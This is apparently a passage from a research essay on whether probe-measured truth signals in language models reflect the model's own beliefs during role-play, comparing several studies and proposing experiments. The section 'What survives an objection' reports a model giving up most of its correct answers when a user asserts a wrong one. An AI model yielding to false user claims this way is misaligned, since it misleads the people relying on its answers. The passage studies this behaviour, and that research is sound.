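| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe training | Answers in a chat, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside a chat |
| Reading position | The answer, "Yes" or "No" | The end of a statement in the user's turn |
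| Subject matter | The model's consciousness; chakras | Outdated science and other old beliefs |
| How the role began | Several turns of conversation | A prompt, examples or further training |

Where the hidden state is read might matter because a user's statement is somebody else's claim, while an answer is in the character's own voice. However, Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the model's turn, and their results did not change significantly. Von Klinski and colleagues' results cast further doubt on both this explanation and the one based on probe training. They included Gemma 3 27B among their models, read the hidden state just after the model's answer, and trained their probe partly on instructed falsehoods, which are much like opposite day. Their signal did not invert, although their conversations were only one turn long.

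The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. In "Do you experience qualia?", a question about subjective experience, "you" could refer to the character the model is playing. If that character is a conscious machine, "yes" is correct about the character, just as "I am a prince" is correct when Hamlet says it. Nobody knows for certain what the right answer is about the model itself. The chakra conversation is better evidence, although it also made the model less accurate about its own identity.

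The likeliest explanation, in my reading of the evidence, would be an earlier commitment, but the report's evidence for it is indirect.

In the long conversations, the model's side had already asserted the disputed claims at length, whereas the historical personas usually encountered each claim for the first time. A signal that tracks what the speaker has committed to would therefore invert in the long conversations and barely change with the personas. It would also barely change after a story, because the claims in a story are the narrator's.

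An experiment could decide between these explanations by applying both probes at both reading positions, using one model, one persona and one set of claims. It would compare three conversations of equal length. In the first, the model plays Darwin and defends the aether. In the second, it plays Darwin and talks only about barnacles. In the third, the user defends the aether while the model takes notes. If commitment matters, the signal for the aether should invert only in the first conversation. An inversion in the second would suggest that the length of the role-play causes it, and an inversion in the third would suggest that exposure to the claims is enough. If the signal inverted with only one probe or at only one position, the original disagreement would be due to how the signal was measured.

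### What survives an objection

Users can also change a model's answer without giving the model a role. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated a user's objection from any alternative answer the user offers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several replies.

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
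| Says the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model corrected 70 percent of its 81 errors when the user stated the correct answer, and gave up 65 percent of its correct answers when the user stated a wrong one. The questions in the two groups differ in difficulty, but the model evidently gave little weight to whether a suggestion was true. The user gave no reasons in any of these replies, so an ideal reasoner would have changed its mind only as far as it trusted the user.

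Tran also trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to later ones. The probe's output rose when the model switched to a correct answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one. On questions left out of the probe's training, it rose by an average of 0.32 for repeated errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the finding did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

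Of the 81 errors that remained after the question was repeated once, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking in a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the wording. The model therefore had a stable default answer that no role or earlier conversation had produced, but it usually gave that answer up when someone stated another. Stability across conversations is thus not enough to show that a model holds a view for reasons.

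Chat training may contribute to this compliance. Ying and colleagues found that it moved the signal for sycophantic falsehoods further from the signals for other kinds of truth.

### Who could own the view

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues give the best-known account of models as role-players in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to an improvising performer because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. It maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. On this account, we should expect the swings in the argument about consciousness.

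Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users interact with something roughly like a character in a story the model is writing. If so, the default beliefs that von Klinski and colleagues recovered may be the Assistant's.

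*Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many. It reserves "persona" for a stable profile of broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that we can recognise again, so many of the characters a model plays would not qualify.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. This fits a view that develops over a long chat, but it fits less well when the signal reverses with every speaker, since a single conversation would then contain two opposing views. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, describe the philosopher Jonathan Birch's more sceptical position that characters are only projections in the user's mind and have no mental states, in which case no character could own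 a view.

Some of a model's tendencies persist from role to role. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed six models in 40 simulated stories and compared what each character did with what the model chose without the persona. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default choice was already acceptable for the character. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. Caution is a habit of conduct, however, rather than an assessment of what is true.

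### Supposing and coming back

People also reason from views they don't hold. To prove there is no largest prime number, a mathematician can begin by supposing that there is one. She accepts whatever follows until she reaches a contradiction, and then discards the supposition. An observer who recorded only the steps she accepted before then might conclude that she believed there was a largest prime. A truth signal that inverts during role-play may likewise show only what the model is currently assuming.

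The mathematician differs from someone who has changed her mind because she can drop the supposition when the proof is over, even with every line still in front of her. Starting a new chat doesn't test whether a model can do the same, because it deletes the conversation along with the role.

Lampinen and colleagues came closer to a proper test. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its answers. The scripted reply criticised the earlier claims as misleading. The margin for questions about chakras then moved substantially back towards the facts but stayed below zero. The margin for general facts also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly. The scripted reply had already indicated which claims were wrong, so the model may only have switched from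 playing a guru to playing a critic.

It would be more informative if the user ended the role-play without commenting on any claim. Researchers could then apply the tests that separate believing from supposing. If the model had kept its own view, the signal should return to the same level after opposite roles, such as a believer in chakras and a debunker. If the signal depended instead on which character the model had last played, there would be little reason to call it the model's own.

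When a model leaves a role and returns to its own assessment, it should keep anything it had good reason to learn during the role-play. Suppose a model plays a Victorian physician who blames cholera on bad air. Partway through, the user steps out of the role-play and provides a laboratory report showing that a well in an unfamiliar town is contaminated. When the role-play ends, the signal for the bad-air theory should fall, while the signal for the contaminated well should stay high. If both fell, the model would have discarded the evidence along with the role. If both stayed high, it would have failed to distinguish the physician's opinions from the report.
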